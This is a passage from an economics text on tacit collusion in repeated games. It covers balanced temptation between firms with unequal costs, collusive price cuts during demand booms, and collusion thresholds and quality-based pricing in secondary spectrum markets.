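Identical firms agree on the best total output, and an equal split is an obvious choice, but firms with different costs disagree about both the total and the split. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* that maximizing joint profit in a quantity game would require the high-cost firm to shut down. Without side payments, that firm would earn nothing and have no reason to accept the agreement.

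Friedman proposed choosing among the possible agreements by a rule he called balanced temptation. A firm's temptation is its one-time gain from deviating divided by its loss in each later period, (D − C)/(C − N). Among efficient agreements, in which no firm could earn more without another earning less, the rule selects the one that gives every firm the same temptation. A firm's patience threshold equals its temptation divided by one plus its temptation, so the rule also equalizes the thresholds. The agreement has to satisfy the firm with the highest threshold. If the thresholds differ, the firms can shift some business to that firm, which lowers its threshold and raises the other's. Once the two are equal, shifting business either way would raise one of them.

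The price-setting firms with costs of 2 and 4 in the previous section followed this rule when they gave the low-cost firm 4/7 of the market. A quantity game is harder because the firms must choose total output and how to divide it at the same time. Martin and colleagues use a market in which the price is 91 minus total output, and one of their seven pairs of unit costs is 16 and 22. The table compares four outcomes in that market, with the low-cost firm first in each pair.

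| | Outputs | Profits | Patience thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 27, 21 | 729, 441 | 0, 0 |
| Balanced temptation | 20.6, 15.5 | 803, 508 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Equal relative gains | 21.1, 15.1 | 819, 495 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Highest joint profit | 37.5, 0 | 1,406, 0 | high-cost firm always deviates |

Under balanced temptation, profit rises by 10% for the low-cost firm and by 15% for the high-cost one. The third outcome, the proportional division, raises both profits by 12%, which sounds fairer, but the high-cost firm then needs a discount factor of at least 0.59. Firms with discount factors of 0.55 could therefore sustain the balanced division but not the proportional one. If their discount factors were only 0.3, they could again collude partially, with outputs of about 23.5 and 18 that leave both just willing to comply.

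Balanced temptation requires the least patience of any efficient agreement, but firms won't necessarily choose it. Martin and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions are profitable, play this quantity game. Of the rules they compared, equal relative gains described the results best overall. They also cite an experiment by Fischer and Normann with contrasting results. Human subjects with unequal costs colluded only when they could talk, and then the less efficient firm did relatively well, as it does under balanced temptation.

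Some games may have no division with equal temptations. In 1973 Friedman published a correction stating that the third proposition of his original article does not hold in general. That proposition appears to be the one that guarantees such a division, because its proof relies on finding an efficient outcome that a certain mapping leaves unchanged. The proof did not account for the mapping sending one point to several. An analyst should therefore calculate the balanced division and check it instead of assuming that one exists.

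In a paper whose abstract Sokol posted, Marc Escrihuela Villar shows that two quantity-setting firms can always sustain some collusion if they are patient enough, however much their costs differ. The less efficient firm determines how much they can collude.

### Why collusive prices may fall in a boom

Varying demand makes full collusion harder to sustain because a price cut is most tempting when demand is high. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, concluded that colluding firms should therefore lower their profits when demand is high. Their model has *N* identical price-setting firms that learn the state of demand before they set prices. The states are independent from one period to the next, so a boom today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow.

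Let π be each firm's profit in the current state under the agreement. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market and gains (*N* − 1)π. It then loses all its future collusive profits, whose expected value today is K. The firm complies if

(N − 1)π ≤ K, where K = δ/(1 − δ) × the average of π over all states.

K is the same in every state, so it puts the same cap on the firms' profit in every period. The monopoly profit may lie under the cap when demand is low but exceed it when demand is high, in which case the firms must cut the price until their profit falls to the cap.

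Suppose two firms have no costs and face total demand of 1 − *p* in a slump and 1.5 − *p* in a boom, where *p* is the price and the two states are equally likely. The monopoly price is 0.50 in a slump and 0.75 in a boom, with profits per firm of 0.125 and 0.281.

| Discount factor | Best sustainable price in a slump | Best sustainable price in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0 (cost) | 0 (cost) |
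| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 18/31 ≈ 0.581 and above | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At a discount factor of 0.55, future profits are worth 0.196 to each firm. The slump profit of 0.125 is below that, so the firms charge the monopoly price. In a boom they can take only 0.196 each, which they earn at a price of 0.34. Keeping the price at 0.50 would earn each firm 0.25, but either could then gain by undercutting the other.

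The ability to adjust the price matters a great deal here. If the two firms could charge only the monopoly price or a price equal to cost, boom profits would be zero. That would cut the value of future collusion to 0.076 and make even the slump price unsustainable, so at δ = 0.55 the firms would earn nothing in either state. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), the working-paper version, makes the general point that an all-or-nothing cartel colludes in fewer states because its members have less to lose by cheating.

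The agreement prescribes these price cuts during booms and every firm complies, so they are not punishments. In this model, a falling price therefore does not prove that a cartel has collapsed.

The result is weaker in other settings. In the working paper's calculations for firms that choose quantities and face linear demand, the collusive price still rises in a boom, but beyond some point it falls as a share of the monopoly price. With another shape of demand, a boom can make deviating less attractive. Rising marginal costs also weaken the result, because a deviator that cannot cheaply serve the whole market gains less from a price cut. In a numerical example with five price-setting firms, the price rises with demand, then falls, then rises again in the strongest booms.

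Lasting booms and limited capacity also affect collusive prices. Michihiro Kandori found in 1991 that these prices can still be lower when demand is high, even if high demand tends to persist. In the same year, John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington found that, for a given level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, because firms have less future profit to protect. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose capacity before competing through predictable demand cycles, and find that collusive prices can again be lower in booms, depending partly on the cost of capacity.

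### Do firms behave this way?

Rotemberg and Saloner argued against the common belief that price wars break out in recessions, for which cement was a standard example. They compared yearly cement prices with US economic growth from 1947 to 1981. Each extra percentage point of growth was associated with a fall of roughly 0.4% to 0.9% in the real price of cement. They conceded that an omitted factor, such as the industry's capacity, might explain part of this. They also cited an earlier study of the car industry by Timothy Bresnahan, which found competitive pricing in the boom year of 1955 and collusive pricing in 1954 and 1956.

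Their third case was the cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years between 1880 and 1886 when the railroads carried the most grain. Low prices might have caused the heavy traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner looked at two outside influences on demand, the size of the national harvest and the number of days ice closed the competing lake route. Ice closed the lakes for as long in 1883 as in 1884, but the 1883 harvest was 12% smaller and the cartel held together. The pattern fits the theory, but there are only seven yearly observations.

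Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the same railroads with more detailed models and found some support for the rival theory of Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms cannot see one another's price cuts and a price war follows unexpectedly weak demand. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* looked across manufacturing and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Margins in concentrated industries were closer to the one-shot equilibrium of a quantity game than to monopoly. However, prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high margins, which favours Rotemberg and Saloner and suggests that some collusive prices do soften in booms.

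Simulated sellers come closer to the theory. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, had two Q-learning programs set prices for an identical product while demand switched at random between high and low. At a medium discount factor, they usually kept prices fairly high when demand was low and charged less when it was high, often close to the competitive price. At a high discount factor, Rotemberg and Saloner would expect the monopoly price in each state, which is higher in booms, but the programs mostly charged the same price in both. The lower boom prices also required both programs to see the state of demand. When only one did, the other treated its boom prices as deviations, and the resulting price wars drove prices down in both states.

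## A market for radio channels and its one-shot equilibrium

In the market for spare radio channels, supply varies and each seller sees only its own, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, demand varies and every firm sees it before setting a price. Sellers' uncertainty about each other's supply changes the one-shot equilibrium and therefore the punishment available under Nash reversion.

### The model

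Kasbekar and Sarkar, in *Pricing Games under Uncertain Competition*, describe a region with *n* licence holders, each with one channel. In each time slot, a licence holder may need the channel for its own traffic, but with probability *q* it can spare the channel and lease it for that slot. Leasing costs the seller *c*. There are *k* buyers, who each want one channel. They take the cheapest offers, choose at random between equal ones, and never pay more than *v*, which can be what a channel is worth to a buyer or a cap set by the regulator. All channels have the same quality, so buyers compare only prices.

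The sellers set their prices simultaneously. Each knows *q* but not which of the others have a channel to spare in the current slot. If there are at least as many buyers as sellers, every seller sells at *v* without competing, so the interesting case has fewer buyers than sellers.

Janssen and Rasmusen had already solved the one-buyer version in *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* (2002). Their 1998 working paper introduces it with a carpenter who bids for a renovation job without knowing whether the owner has asked anyone else. A seller faces the same problem when a rival may be at capacity or closed by a strike. Kasbekar and Sarkar add several buyers, sellers who differ in how often they have a spare channel, and buyers whose price limits the sellers do not know. They also repeat the game, which makes Nash reversion possible. The survey *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*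 (2015) contrasts their model with an earlier one in which colluding sellers always have spectrum to offer.

### Why no fixed price is an equilibrium

Rasmusen (1996), an early draft of the article with Janssen, shows that a market with two sellers and one buyer has no equilibrium in which each seller charges a single fixed price.

- **Equal prices above cost.** A seller with a channel loses the buyer if the rival also has one and wins the random draw, so it sells with probability 1 − *q*/2. By charging slightly less, it would sell for certain.
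- **Different prices.** The cheaper seller always sells and could raise its price almost to its rival's without losing the buyer.
- **Both prices equal to cost.** Neither seller earns anything. A seller that charged *v* would still sell whenever its rival had no channel, and would earn (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*) on average.

If *q* is 1, the last argument fails and both sellers charge cost, as in ordinary price competition. Charging cost is no longer an equilibrium if there is any chance that the rival has nothing to sell.

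### How the sellers randomize

In equilibrium, each seller draws its price at random from a range. It randomizes only among prices that give it the same expected profit, and this condition determines the price distribution.

Let F(*x*) be the probability that a seller with a channel charges *x* or less. A seller charging *x* loses the buyer only if its rival has a channel and has charged less, which happens with probability *q*F(*x*). Its expected profit is therefore

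(x − c)(1 − qF(x)).

The derivation for two sellers has four steps.

1. No single price can have a positive probability, because the rival would gain by charging slightly less than that price.
2. The highest price in the range must be *v*. A seller charging the highest price sells only if its rival has no channel, so it loses nothing by going up to the ceiling.
3. Charging *v* yields (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*) on average, so every other price in the range must yield the same amount.
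4. The lowest price always wins the buyer. It must therefore exceed cost by exactly (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*), which makes it *v* − *q*(*v* − *c*).

Setting the expected profit equal to (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*) at every price in between gives

F(x) = (x − L) / (q(x − c)), where L = v − q(v − c).

Suppose the ceiling is 10, leasing costs nothing and *q* is 0.5. Prices then run from 5 to 10, and a seller expects to earn 5 at any price in that range. A seller charging 5 always sells. One charging 8 faces a cheaper offer with probability 0.375, so it sells with probability 0.625. One charging 10 sells half the time. Half of all offers are below 6.67.

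If *q* is 0.9, the range widens to between 1 and 10, and half of all offers are below 1.82. If *q* is 0.1, no seller charges less than 9. Kasbekar and Sarkar compare the sellers to a shop that has a regular price of *v* and holds sales at unpredictable times.

With more sellers and buyers, *w*, the probability that at least *k* of a seller's rivals have a channel, replaces *q* in the formulas for the price range and expected profit. Prices range from *v* − *w*(*v* − *c*) to *v*, and a seller with a channel expects a profit of (*v* − *c*)(1 − *w*).

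Kasbekar and Sarkar first proved that this is the only equilibrium in which all sellers behave alike, and in *Spectrum Pricing Games with Arbitrary Bandwidth Availability Probabilities* they show that there are no other equilibria. Sellers therefore cannot punish a deviator by switching to an equilibrium that is especially bad for that seller, as firms with unequal costs could in Miklós-Thal's model.

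The result applies to a single location. Neighbouring towns cannot use the same band at once without interference, so a seller with customers in both must choose between them. With two such towns, one buyer in each, and two sellers in total, there are three one-shot equilibria. In two of them, each seller serves a different town and charges *v* without any threat of punishment.

### What competition costs the sellers

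If the two sellers acted as one, they would charge *v* and make a sale whenever at least one of them had a channel, which has probability *q*(2 − *q*). Under competition, each has a channel with probability *q* and then expects (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*), for a joint profit of 2*q*(1 − *q*)(*v* − *c*). Dividing one by the other gives

efficiency = 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

Efficiency is 67% when *q* is 0.5 and 18% when *q* is 0.9. The buyer gets a channel in the same slots whether or not the sellers collude, so the efficiency loss comes entirely from lower prices, and the buyer gains what the sellers lose. With a ceiling of 10, no costs and *q* = 0.5, the buyer pays 6.67 on average for a channel.

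Two competing sellers' joint profit peaks at *q* = 0.5, and they earn no more when each has a spare channel 90% of the time than when each has one 10% of the time. Profit also falls quickly as more sellers compete. With one buyer and *q* = 0.5, Janssen and Rasmusen's formula for industry profit gives an efficiency of 43% for three sellers, 16% for five and 1% for ten.

In large markets, efficiency depends almost entirely on whether the expected number of spare channels, *nq*, exceeds the number of buyers. With fifty sellers and *q* = 0.5, the expected supply is 25 channels, and the general formula in Kasbekar and Sarkar gives an efficiency of 10% with 20 buyers, 53% with 25 and 93% with 30. They prove that, as the market grows, efficiency tends to zero if the number of buyers per seller stays below *q* and to 1 if it stays above *q*. In a large market the proportion of sellers with a spare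 channel is nearly certain, so each seller can predict whether channels will be scarce and set its price accordingly.

### Reverting to the one-shot equilibrium

To collude, every seller charges *v* whenever it has a channel. If any seller ever charges another price, they all draw their prices from the one-shot equilibrium distribution from then on. In Kasbekar and Sarkar's formal statement, each seller reacts only to the others' prices. Ray's example showed that a seller must also react to its own price cuts. Kasbekar and Sarkar's general description of the strategy includes this, since everyone switches after any deviation.

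The usual threshold formula needs an adjustment here. Measure profits in units of *v* − *c*. A seller with a channel expects C = 1 − *q*/2 under collusion, can get practically D = 1 by undercutting, and expects N = 1 − *q* in the one-shot equilibrium. Putting these into (D − C)/(D − N) gives 1/2 for every *q*, which is wrong. A seller that is tempted to cut its price has a channel now, but it will have one in only a fraction *q* of later slots. The future loss has to be multiplied by that fraction:

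- **Gain in the current slot:** D − C = *q*/2
- **Expected loss in each later slot:** *q*(C − N) = *q*²/2

The loss per slot is *q* times the gain, so the seller stays in line if *q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives

δ* = 1/(1 + q).

Kasbekar and Sarkar's formula for any number of sellers and buyers is

δ* = (w − β)/(w − β + qβ).

Here β is the probability that at least *k* rivals have a channel and a seller charging *v* still makes a sale because buyers pick it from among the equal offers. The gain from undercutting is *w* − β, and the expected loss in each later slot is *q*β. With two sellers and one buyer, *w* is *q* and β is *q*/2, so the minimum discount factor is again 1/(1 + *q*). An earlier version, *Spectrum Pricing Games with Bandwidth Uncertainty and Spatial Reuse in Cognitive Radio Networks*, states only that a discount factor this high is sufficient, while the later version proves that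 it is also necessary.

The ceiling and the leasing cost cancel out, so neither affects the threshold. The table compares the two-seller market with one that has twenty sellers and ten buyers.

| Chance of a spare channel (*q*) | Two sellers: one-shot efficiency | Two sellers: threshold | Twenty sellers: one-shot efficiency | Twenty sellers: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.91 | nearly 100% | 0.52 |
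| 0.2 | 89% | 0.83 | nearly 100% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 55% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.56 | under 1% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.53 | under 1% | 0.47 |

With two sellers, the punishment is mild when channels are scarce. A seller who undercuts its rival gains if the rival has a channel in the current slot, but the punishment lowers its profit only in later slots when both have one. If each has a spare channel in one slot out of ten, both do in only one slot out of a hundred. As *q* approaches 1, the threshold falls to 1/2, the same as for two ordinary price-setting firms.

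Sellers need more patience to collude when supply is scarce, but this does them little harm because they then have little to gain from colluding. At *q* = 0.1, sellers too impatient to sustain *v* still get 95% of the collusive profit by competing. Impatient sellers lose more at intermediate values of *q*. At *q* = 0.5, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 cannot sustain *v*, and they lose a third of the collusive profit.

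Agreeing on a lower price would not help the sellers sustain collusion, although a less ambitious agreement did help the firms in the quantity game. The sellers' one-shot profit is (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*) whatever price they agree on, so a lower agreed price brings collusive profit closer to it. With a ceiling of 10, no costs and *q* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 at a price of 10 but 0.80 at a price of 8. At 6.67, collusion is no more profitable than competition. The ceiling is therefore the easiest common price to sustain as well as the most profitable.

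With twenty sellers, by contrast, the threshold first falls and then rises as channels become more plentiful. When ten buyers face a supply that rarely exceeds ten channels, a seller charging *v* almost always finds a buyer and so gains little by undercutting. When supply is plentiful, the gain from undercutting grows faster than the punishment. The threshold also rises with the number of sellers. With ten buyers and *q* = 0.5, it is 0.18 for 12 sellers, 0.30 for 20 and 0.47 for 28.

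Limited supply affects other cartels in a similar way. Brock and Scheinkman (1985), in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, study price-setting firms that can each produce only up to a fixed amount. An additional firm reduces every other firm's share of the collusive profit but makes the cartel's collapse more costly for all of them, so the highest price they can sustain may rise or fall.

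Impatience would rarely prevent collusion here, as with firms that reset their prices monthly. Ghosh, Sarkar and Berry (2016), in *The value of Side Information in the Secondary Spectrum Markets*, expect slots to last from seconds to hours. With one-hour slots and 10% annual interest, two sellers could sustain *v* as long as each had a spare channel more often than about once in ten years.

### Why efficiency is exactly 1

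If the sellers are patient enough, Nash reversion lets them earn the full collusive profit. In every slot the buyers take as many channels as they can at the highest price they will accept, so no other arrangement could earn the sellers more in total. Sellers can also follow the rule without communicating. A seller doesn't need to know who else has a channel, and the buyers' random choice between equal offers affects only which seller gets paid.

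This depends on the channels being alike. The result of Ghosh and Sarkar for channels of varying quality only approaches that maximum.

### Sellers with unequal supply

The threshold of 1/(1 + *q*) also assumes that both sellers have a spare channel equally often. Suppose one has a channel 80% of the time and the other 40%, with a price ceiling of 10 and no costs. In Kasbekar and Sarkar's one-shot equilibrium, both draw prices between 6 and 10, except that the seller that has a channel more often charges 10 half the time. Each expects to earn 6 whenever it has a channel.

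If both instead agree to charge 10 and buyers choose between them at random, the seller with less supply makes a sale with probability 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. It again expects 6, so it gains nothing from colluding and the threat of reversion cannot stop it from undercutting. The seller with less supply benefits from this agreement only if it has a channel more than half as often as its rival. Smaller differences in supply also make collusion harder. If one seller has a channel 80% of the time and the other 60%, they need a discount factor of at least 0.77 to collude, compared with 0.63 if both have one 60% of the time.

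### What the sellers must know

The calculation assumes that every seller knows how many sellers and buyers there are, how often each seller has a spare channel and the most that buyers will pay. Kasbekar and Sarkar relax some of these assumptions for the one-shot game. If the number of buyers varies at random, the sellers average over the possibilities when they calculate *w*, and the rest of the solution is unchanged. If there is only one buyer and the sellers don't know the buyer's limit, the highest price in the range is what a lone seller would charge. For example, if the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10, leasing is free and *q* is 0.5, two sellers draw prices between 1.46 and 5.

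Sellers might also pay to find out whether their rivals have a channel, perhaps from companies that operate sensors in the US 3.5 GHz band. Ghosh and colleagues add this option to the one-shot game with two sellers and one buyer. When the information is accurate and costs both sellers the same, each buys it some of the time, but their expected profit remains (*v* − *c*)(1 − *q*). The punishment is therefore as harsh as before. The information also doesn't help a deviator, who is already certain to sell at a price just below *v*, so the threshold does not change.

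If the information contains errors, the sellers compete less aggressively and earn more in the one-shot equilibrium. Reverting to that equilibrium is then a milder punishment, so sellers need more patience to collude.

Reversion depends most heavily on the assumption that every seller sees and remembers all past prices. A seller that charges *v* and fails to sell may have lost a random draw or been undercut. If it saw only its own sales, it could not tell which had happened.

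## Setting the collusive penalty when channel quality varies

Sellers with identical channels can collude by all charging the highest price buyers will pay. When channels differ in quality, the sellers also have to agree how much more to charge for a better one, and their joint profit depends on which channels the buyers take. Ghosh and Sarkar (2014), in *Quality Sensitive Price Competition in Spectrum Oligopoly-Part 1*, work out the one-shot equilibrium of such a market and a schedule of penalties that patient sellers can sustain by Nash reversion.

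### Quality and penalties

As in Kasbekar and Sarkar's market, each seller has one channel, there are fewer buyers than sellers, and no seller knows what the others have to offer. An available channel is now in one of *n* quality states, from 1 (worst) to *n* (best), and its state varies with the licence holder's own traffic and with radio conditions. State *i* has probability *q*ᵢ, and the states of different channels are independent.

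Buyers rank offers by penalty and refuse any with a penalty above *v*. Once a seller knows the quality of its channel, each price corresponds to exactly one penalty, so sellers in effect choose penalties. At a given penalty, a better channel sells for a higher price.

The running example has two sellers, one buyer and a ceiling *v* of 10. In each slot a seller has a low-quality channel with probability 0.3, a high-quality one with probability 0.3, and nothing to sell with probability 0.4. Leasing costs nothing. The buyer will pay 2 more for a high-quality channel, so a seller offering penalty *x* charges *x* for low quality and *x* + 2 for high quality.

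Ghosh and Sarkar need one condition on how buyers weigh price against quality. A cut in the penalty must reduce the profit margin on a worse channel by a larger percentage than on a better one. In the example, cutting the penalty from 10 to 5 reduces the margin on a low-quality channel by 50%, but reduces the margin on a high-quality channel by only 42%, from 12 to 7. The condition always holds when the penalty equals price minus a quality index.

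### What happens without collusion

In the one-shot equilibrium, sellers draw their penalties at random, as they do when channels are identical, but each quality has its own range, and the ranges do not overlap. The best channels have the lowest penalties, the next best have the range just above, and the worst have a range that ends at *v*. Buyers therefore strictly prefer better channels. A seller with a good channel loses more when it fails to sell, so it makes a sale more likely by charging less than the price that would leave buyers indifferent between channels.

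The ranges come from working down from *v*. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that there are at least as many rivals with channels of quality *i* or better as there are buyers. In the example, *w*₁ is 0.6 and *w*₂ is 0.3.

1. A low-quality seller offering 10 sells only if its rival has no channel, so it expects 10 × 0.4 = 4.
2. At the bottom of its range, it loses only to high-quality channels and sells with probability 0.7. It must again expect 4, so the bottom is 4/0.7 = 5.71.
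3. The high-quality range starts where the low-quality range stops. A high-quality seller offering 5.71 charges 7.71 and sells with probability 0.7, so it expects 5.40.
4. At the bottom of the high-quality range, the seller always sells. It must charge 5.40, which is a penalty of 3.40.

Each seller therefore expects 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 5.40 = 2.82 per slot, or 5.64 for the two together. If they acted as one, they would sell the best available channel at a penalty of 10. They would earn 12 in the 51% of slots where at least one of them has a high-quality channel and 10 in the 33% where their best channel is low-quality, for a joint maximum of 9.42 per slot. The efficiency of the one-shot equilibrium is therefore 5.64/9.42, or 60%. The whole loss again comes from lower prices, since the buyer gets the best available channel either way.

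In an example with about twenty sellers, ten buyers and three qualities, Ghosh and Sarkar set *v* at 100. Sellers offer the best channels at penalties between 17.28 and 17.35, the middle ones at 17.35 to 22.86, and the worst at 22.86 to 100. They also show that as such a market grows, if there are enough buyers for all the good channels but not for the poor ones as well, profit on the poor channels falls to zero, and a good channel earns only what buyers will pay for its advantage over a poor one. Quality changes from slot to slot, so every seller still earns the same profit on average.

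Ghosh and Sarkar prove that this equilibrium is the only one, as in the one-quality market. Other equilibria exist if a penalty cut reduces the margin on every quality by the same proportion. In one of them, sellers draw their penalties from the same range whatever the quality of their channel. Each seller's expected profit is the same as in the equilibrium with separate ranges, so reverting to it would be no harsher a punishment.

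### A small discount for good channels

If the sellers all agreed to offer *v*, the buyer would be indifferent between a good channel and a poor one and would choose at random. In 18% of slots in the example, one seller has a high-quality channel and the other a low-quality one. The buyer would take the poorer channel in half of those slots, and the sellers would earn 10 instead of 12. Their joint profit would be 9.24 per slot, an efficiency of 98.1%.

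Ghosh and Sarkar's strategy avoids this loss with a discount that rises with channel quality. A seller whose channel has quality *i* offers *v* − ε*ᵢ*, where ε*ᵢ* is zero for the worst quality and larger for each better one. Any deviation from this schedule triggers Nash reversion.

Even a tiny discount ε on high-quality channels makes buyers take those first. The sellers lose ε on each one they sell, so their joint profit in the example is 9.42 − 0.51ε. They can get as close to 9.42 as they like by shrinking ε, but they cannot reach it, because at ε = 0 buyers choose at random again.

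Besides rising with quality, the discounts must satisfy two conditions:

- **Collusion must beat competition at every quality.** The agreed penalty for quality *i* cannot lie below the top of that quality's one-shot range. In the example, the high-quality discount can be at most 10 − 5.71 = 4.29.
- **The discount must be worth giving.** A certain sale at *v* − ε*ᵢ* must earn at least as much as an offer of *v* that succeeds with probability 1 − *w*ᵢ. A high-quality seller offering 10 charges 12, and 12 × 0.7 is 8.4, so the agreed price must be at least 8.4. This limits the discount to 3.6.

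Theorem 7 in Ghosh and Sarkar's paper shows that, for any discounts meeting these conditions, the strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the discount factor exceeds a threshold that is less than 1.

### How the proof works

As in Friedman's proof, only deviations from the agreed schedule need checking.

Let *m*ᵢ be the seller's margin at the agreed penalty for quality *i*. Let βᵢ, like β in the one-quality market, be the probability of a sale that depends on buyers choosing randomly between equal offers. A seller who keeps to the agreement sells with probability 1 − *w*ᵢ + βᵢ.

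1. **Offering a lower penalty.** The deviator sells for certain at best, and its margin is no more than *m*ᵢ. It gains at most *m*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − βᵢ).
2. **Offering a higher penalty.** The deviator sells with probability 1 − *w*ᵢ at most. By the second condition on the discounts, it then earns no more than *m*ᵢ, so the same limit on the gain applies.
3. **Losing future profit.** By the first condition, a seller of quality *i* earns no more than *m*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ) in the one-shot equilibrium. The punishment therefore costs at least the average of *m*ⱼβⱼ over the qualities the seller may have in a later slot, which is S = *q*₁*m*₁β₁ + … + *q*ₙ*m*ₙβₙ.

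The seller keeps to the agreement if

δ ≥ *m*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − βᵢ) / [*m*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − βᵢ) + S].

The right-hand side is below 1 because S is positive. A seller must not gain by deviating, whichever quality it draws, so the discount factor must be at least the largest of these values. With a single quality, the margins cancel and the formula becomes Kasbekar and Sarkar's exact threshold. With several qualities, the formula gives a sufficient discount factor, but one that can be much higher than necessary.

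### Choosing the discount

We need the actual gains and losses to calculate the exact threshold for the example. If the discount is 0.1, high-quality sellers offer 9.9 and low-quality sellers offer 10.

A low-quality seller who complies sells whenever its rival has no channel, and half the time when its rival also has a low-quality one. It therefore sells with probability 0.55 and expects a profit of 5.5. By offering slightly less than 9.9, it would sell for certain and earn almost 9.9, a gain of 4.4. In each later slot, a seller expects 4.68 under the agreement and 2.82 after reversion, a loss of 1.86. The threshold is 4.4/(4.4 + 1.86), or 0.702.

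A high-quality seller already sells 85% of the time, so it gains much less from undercutting. Its profit rises from 10.1 to 11.9, and its threshold is only 0.49. The low-quality seller therefore determines whether the agreement holds. The table repeats the calculation for larger discounts and for an agreement in which everyone offers *v*.

| Agreement | Efficiency | Threshold with low quality | Threshold with high quality | Sufficient bound from the proof |
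|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.702 | 0.489 | 0.820 |
| Discount of 1 | 94.6% | 0.682 | 0.502 | 0.826 |
| Discount of 3 | 83.8% | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.840 |
| Everyone offers *v* | 98.1% | 0.625 | 0.667 | – |

Up to a discount of 3, a larger discount makes collusion easier to sustain because a low-quality seller has to cut its price further to beat a high-quality rival. Beyond 3, a low-quality seller does better by undercutting only other low-quality sellers, which earns it 10 × 0.7 = 7. Larger discounts then no longer reduce what it earns by cheating, but they still reduce the profits it would lose. At the largest discount the conditions allow, 3.6, the threshold is back up to 0.607.

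Some small discounts give a lower threshold than others, but any small discount raises it compared with an agreement to offer *v* throughout, from 0.667 to about 0.70. The discount moves business from the low-quality seller, whose chance of a sale falls from 0.70 to 0.55, to the high-quality one, so the low-quality seller is more tempted to cheat. Every discount between about 0.35 and 1.47, including a discount of 1, is worse for the sellers on both counts than no discount.

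The best choice among these agreements depends on the discount factor. Sellers with a discount factor above about 0.70 should choose a very small discount and collect nearly the full profit. Slightly less patient sellers, down to 0.667, should all offer *v*. Below that, they need a substantial discount. At 0.6, for example, an agreement with a discount of 2.7 is just sustainable and yields 85% of the maximum profit, compared with 60% from competing. Below 0.571, no schedule of this kind is sustainable.

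At a discount of 0.1, the proof's sufficient bound is 0.820, so an analyst who treated it as the exact threshold would wrongly conclude that sellers with a discount factor of 0.75 cannot collude. The bound also rises with the discount, while the exact threshold falls. Almost all of the error arises because the proof allows a high-quality seller's one-shot profit to be as high as 8.33 when it is actually 5.40, which makes the punishment look milder than it is. The bound is still enough to prove Theorem 7, which requires only that some discount factor below 1 works.

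### When rivals cannot see quality

In Ghosh and Sarkar's strategy, sellers revert if a rival offers anything but the agreed penalty for its channel's quality. They can follow this strategy only if they learn the quality of one another's channels after each slot. Sometimes they will, because buyers need both price and quality to rank the offers, and a public listing of both would be visible to rivals too.

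Suppose instead that sellers see only one another's penalties, perhaps because an exchange publishes a single score for each offer. A low-quality seller can then offer 9.9, and its rival will assume that it has a high-quality channel. It sells with probability 0.85 and expects 8.4 instead of 5.5. It can do this in every slot without setting off the punishment, so it won't keep to the schedule, however patient it is. If both sellers did this, they would always offer 9.9 whatever their quality, with an efficiency of 97%.

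To stop the copying, the discount must be large enough that a low-quality seller would rather offer 10. This requires (10 − ε) × 0.85 ≤ 5.5, or a discount of at least 3.53, just under the limit of 3.6. Efficiency falls to 80.9%. Sellers do better if they all offer *v*, whatever their quality. A low-quality seller then has nobody to copy, and any other penalty is an obvious deviation. The sellers collect 98.1% with a threshold of 0.667, and the high-quality seller becomes the most tempted to undercut.

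A short calculation shows why the discount costs so much. Let L and H be the probabilities that a seller with a low-quality and a high-quality channel makes a sale. A low-quality seller earns 10L. For it not to gain by copying a high-quality seller, the high-quality seller can earn at most 10L + 2H, where 2 is the extra amount its better channel brings on each sale. The average of the two is 10L + H. Because the two qualities are equally likely, raising H lowers L by the same amount, so the sellers lose ten times as much as they gain. With these probabilities, separating the qualities would be profitable only if the buyer valued the better channel at 20 more instead of 2.

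The conclusion changes again if sellers see prices but not quality or penalties. A low-quality seller cannot copy the high-quality price of 11.9, since its penalty would also be 11.9 and the buyer would refuse. But a high-quality seller might cheat by charging the low-quality price of 10 with a penalty of 8, which would make it certain to sell. If everyone is supposed to offer *v*, cheating earns 10 instead of 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, and a rival who sees only the price cannot detect it, so the agreement fails. The discount of 0.1 still works, because a high-quality seller that complies expects to earn 10.1. Discounts of up to 0.235 work in this case, although they would not if the buyer valued the better channel at less than about 1.8 more.

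An analyst has to establish what sellers can observe before choosing the schedule, because the same discount of 0.1 can be sustained when rivals see quality or price but not when they see only penalties.

### Rigid prices when costs are private

Cartels face the same problem when each member's costs are secret. A high-quality channel in the example works like a lower cost, since it earns its seller 2 more at any penalty. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) studies price-setting firms that sell identical products. Each firm's unit cost changes at random every period, and only that firm sees it, while everyone sees the prices. Buyers purchase a fixed amount at any price up to a limit.

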